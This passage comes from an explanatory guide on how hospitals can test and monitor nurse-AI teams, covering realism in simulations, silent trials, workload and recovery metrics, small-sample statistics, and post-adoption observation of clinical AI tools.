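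Rejecting the software would leave the ward with a nurse who misses three patients in ten under high load. The hospital might do better to keep the software and either give the nurse a second person to call on or display the age of the readings more clearly, then run the grid again.

### Which kinds of realism matter

A test can be realistic in its equipment, task demands, stakes or participants' expertise. Few tests are realistic in all four ways, so designers have to decide which ones their prediction of the team's performance depends on.

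A drawing of the phone's screen is enough to test whether nurses understand a line giving the age of a reading. To test whether they notice it during a busy hour, the team needs eight simulated patients and plenty of interruptions, although the phone can still be a mock-up. Time pressure can be the most important demand. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of decision support for trauma care, where staff must decide quickly with limited information. A test of such a system would remove the main difficulty if it let participants study the output at leisure.

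Participants' expertise matters when the prediction depends on judgement. A student may not know what it means when the patient in bed 6 goes quiet, so testing with students would underestimate what the nurse adds, while testing with only the ward's best nurses would overestimate it. In the Oxford experiment, members of the public were the right participants because the chatbots were meant for them.

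Stakes are the hardest condition to reproduce. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Fear might make people check advice more carefully or follow it more blindly, and a safe test can't show which. Equipment is easier to improve with money, so design teams may be tempted to overspend on it. A test in a replica ward where the nurse has nothing else to do would reveal less about alerts than one in a meeting room with a realistic workload.

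### From the laboratory to live work

The four usual settings answer different questions:

| Setting | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task | Whether one feature changes people's judgement | Whether they would use that feature amid other work |
| Simulator | How people handle peaks, interruptions and failures that would be dangerous on a ward | How often these happen, or how people behave after months of use |
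| Silent trial | How accurate the machine is on live data, and whether the data arrive in time | How people respond to the machine |
| Limited live use | Effects on staff, patients and other departments | Rare failures, or effects that take years to appear |

In a silent trial, the machine processes live data while staff work as usual without seeing its output. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* describes a similar comparison at a hospital in Riyadh. After an emergency physician assessed each patient's urgency, a research assistant entered the same information into ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4. When the physician and ChatGPT disagreed, a consultant reviewed the case without knowing either decision. The consultant did not review the cases where they agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have gone unnoticed. The ward's team could catch some of these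 mistakes by having someone review a sample of the agreements too.

Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* reports that more than 500 nurses took part in a larger, two-month comparison in New York. HealthDay's *AI Might Be Able to Ease ER Overcrowding and Boarding* reports that the nurses predicted which patients would need admission with about 81% accuracy, and the AI model with 85%, across nearly 47,000 visits.

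These figures don't show how accurate nurses would be if they saw the model's predictions. If the model was wrong only about patients the nurses also got wrong, even perfect use of both predictions would give 85% accuracy. If their mistakes never overlapped, perfect use would give 100%. But nurses might follow the model when it is wrong and do worse than they do alone, as in the intensive care experiment.

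Nobody acts on the alerts in a silent trial, so a patient's later course shows more clearly than in live use whether an alert was right. The hospital must decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is about to die. Showing it to staff would spoil that part of the trial, but withholding it may be indefensible.

In the Thai eye clinics, a silent trial could have revealed how many photographs the system would reject, but only live use could reveal that nurses would discourage patients from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* points to DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical use that emphasises human factors and signs of harm. In the ward example, live use could be limited to one ward for a few weeks, with a second nurse on call and a rule for switching the software off.

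Live use also reveals effects on other departments. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports on CONCERN, a hospital early warning system. Patients monitored with it had hospital stays that were more than half a day shorter on average and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. Because the other outcomes improved, the extra transfers probably reflect earlier action more than false alarms, but the intensive care unit still needs beds for them.

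Live use is also the only way to learn what patients think of a system. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients at a primary care clinic filled in a questionnaire about whether the chatbot listened to them and seemed honest. Such ratings help predict whether patients will use a system, but they don't measure its accuracy, because a patient can trust a chatbot that is wrong.

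Hospitals that buy finished software can do some of this testing before the purchase, when they have more influence over the design. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* recommends supplementing the vendor's demonstration with usability tests, on-site trial installations and scenarios written by the hospital.

### Measuring more than the outcome

Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that mission outcomes alone can't reveal a team's weaknesses, because a team can succeed by luck. Writing for US military testers, they sort measures into capability (what the team could do beforehand), interaction (how it worked together) and performance (what resulted). Their example is a rescue team with a drone that finds survivors, a robot that pulls them out and a medic who treats them. The number of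 people saved would not show whether the drone had alerted the robot to the most seriously injured first.

Their list contains dozens of measures, far too many for a ward, so the ward's team can choose a few for each prediction. When the software stops at two o'clock, the team can record whether a deteriorating patient gets treatment in time (outcome) and whether the nurse checks the time of the last score (process). The team can also measure workload by timing how long the nurse takes to answer a routine message, and by asking the nurse to rate it on the NASA-TLX after the run.

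Measuring recovery requires at least two times, one for detecting the failure and one for restoring the function. Suppose the nurse notices the failure at 2:20, 20 minutes after it began, and has a current score for all eight patients by 3:10, 50 minutes later. A better display could shorten the first period but would hardly affect the second, because measuring eight patients takes 40 minutes and working out the scores takes eight. If the designers had only the 70-minute total, they would not know which period to try to shorten.

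Participants can misjudge their own performance. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 experiment by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to time participants' work.

Outcome measures can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* warns that reduced prescribing may look safe when patients are being denied treatment they need. Similarly, fewer calls to the ward's doctor could mean better judgement or a nurse who trusts low scores too much, so the team also has to check what happened to the patients nobody called about.

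### Rare events and small samples

Simulator tests are usually small. Most of the Ohio State group's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. With 20 nurses in each cell of the grid, the ward could conclude that a fall from 14 correct judgements to 6 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could not conclude that 19 is better than 17.

A small number of runs without a failure is also weak evidence that the failure is rare. If a failure never occurs in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 14% for 20 runs. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 runs without a failure, more than most hospitals could run.

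The team can learn more by using a silent trial to measure how often the software is wrong and a simulator to measure how often nurses fail to correct it. Suppose 100 patients a year deteriorate and the software misses five of them. In the low-load row of the grid, five of 20 nurses failed to correct the software, which suggests about 1.25 missed patients a year. With only 20 nurses, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%, or 0.4 to 2.5 missed patients a year. The estimate is rough, but collecting the same information on the ward could take years and would harm patients.

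Staged errors may make people look more alert than they are. A nurse who sees three wrong scores in an hour will start checking, but may not if wrong scores appear only once a month. Testers can include many correct scores and wait until afterwards to tell participants that some were wrong. Even so, the first error in a session is probably the best guide to real behaviour.

### What a failed test changes

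When a prediction fails, the designers have to find out which analysis was wrong. If the nurse saw the alert but had no time to act, the workload profile needs correcting. If nobody noticed that the software had stopped, either the interdependence table omitted an observability requirement or the display didn't meet that requirement well enough. If an experienced nurse noticed a patient's decline from a cue that nobody had listed, the task analysis needs another interview.

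The Ohio State group's caution about patches applies here. The obvious fix for the grid's worst result is to put a warning beside every score based on old readings. If the ward still measures patients every four hours, that warning would appear on three quarters of the scores, and nurses would soon stop reading it. The team would have to rerun every cell, including those where the nurses had done well, because the warning could do harm there by making them doubt correct scores.

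Roth and colleagues also want testers to examine new technologies together, because devices that work well separately can give conflicting information. For example, if a ward adds bedside sensors to its risk software, a sensor might sound an alarm for bed 3 while the phone still shows a low risk score.

### Watching the ward after adoption

People in a test are new to the machine. After a year, they will have learned when to trust it, found shortcuts and perhaps lost some skills. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments on repeated use, but few hospitals could run one for a year. They can instead keep observing staff as they use the machine.

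In interviews for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, nurses described AI tools as a source of instant knowledge that "effectively masked experience deficits among junior nurses". This helps on an ordinary night, but a manager may not discover the missing experience until the software fails. Emergency nurses interviewed for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* regarded critical checking of AI output as one of their core skills. If they are right, training should cover checking, and the workload profile should include the time it takes, which the first version left out.

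Some of the figures can come from the record, such as the time from an alert to the next set of readings and how often nurses mark a reading as wrong. If nurses stop marking readings as wrong, the data may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking, so someone has to review a sample. Another useful figure is the share of deteriorating patients whom a nurse reports before the software does. If that share falls steadily, the software may have become faster, or nurses may now be waiting for it.

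Logs won't show a new workaround, such as nurses entering an estimated breathing rate to make a reminder disappear. The hospital therefore has to repeat some of the original shadowing, first after a few months and then after any large change in staffing or software. It can also use planned maintenance to test whether staff can still work out a score by hand. If the software has to go offline for two hours, for example, the hospital can warn the staff and put an extra nurse on the ward.
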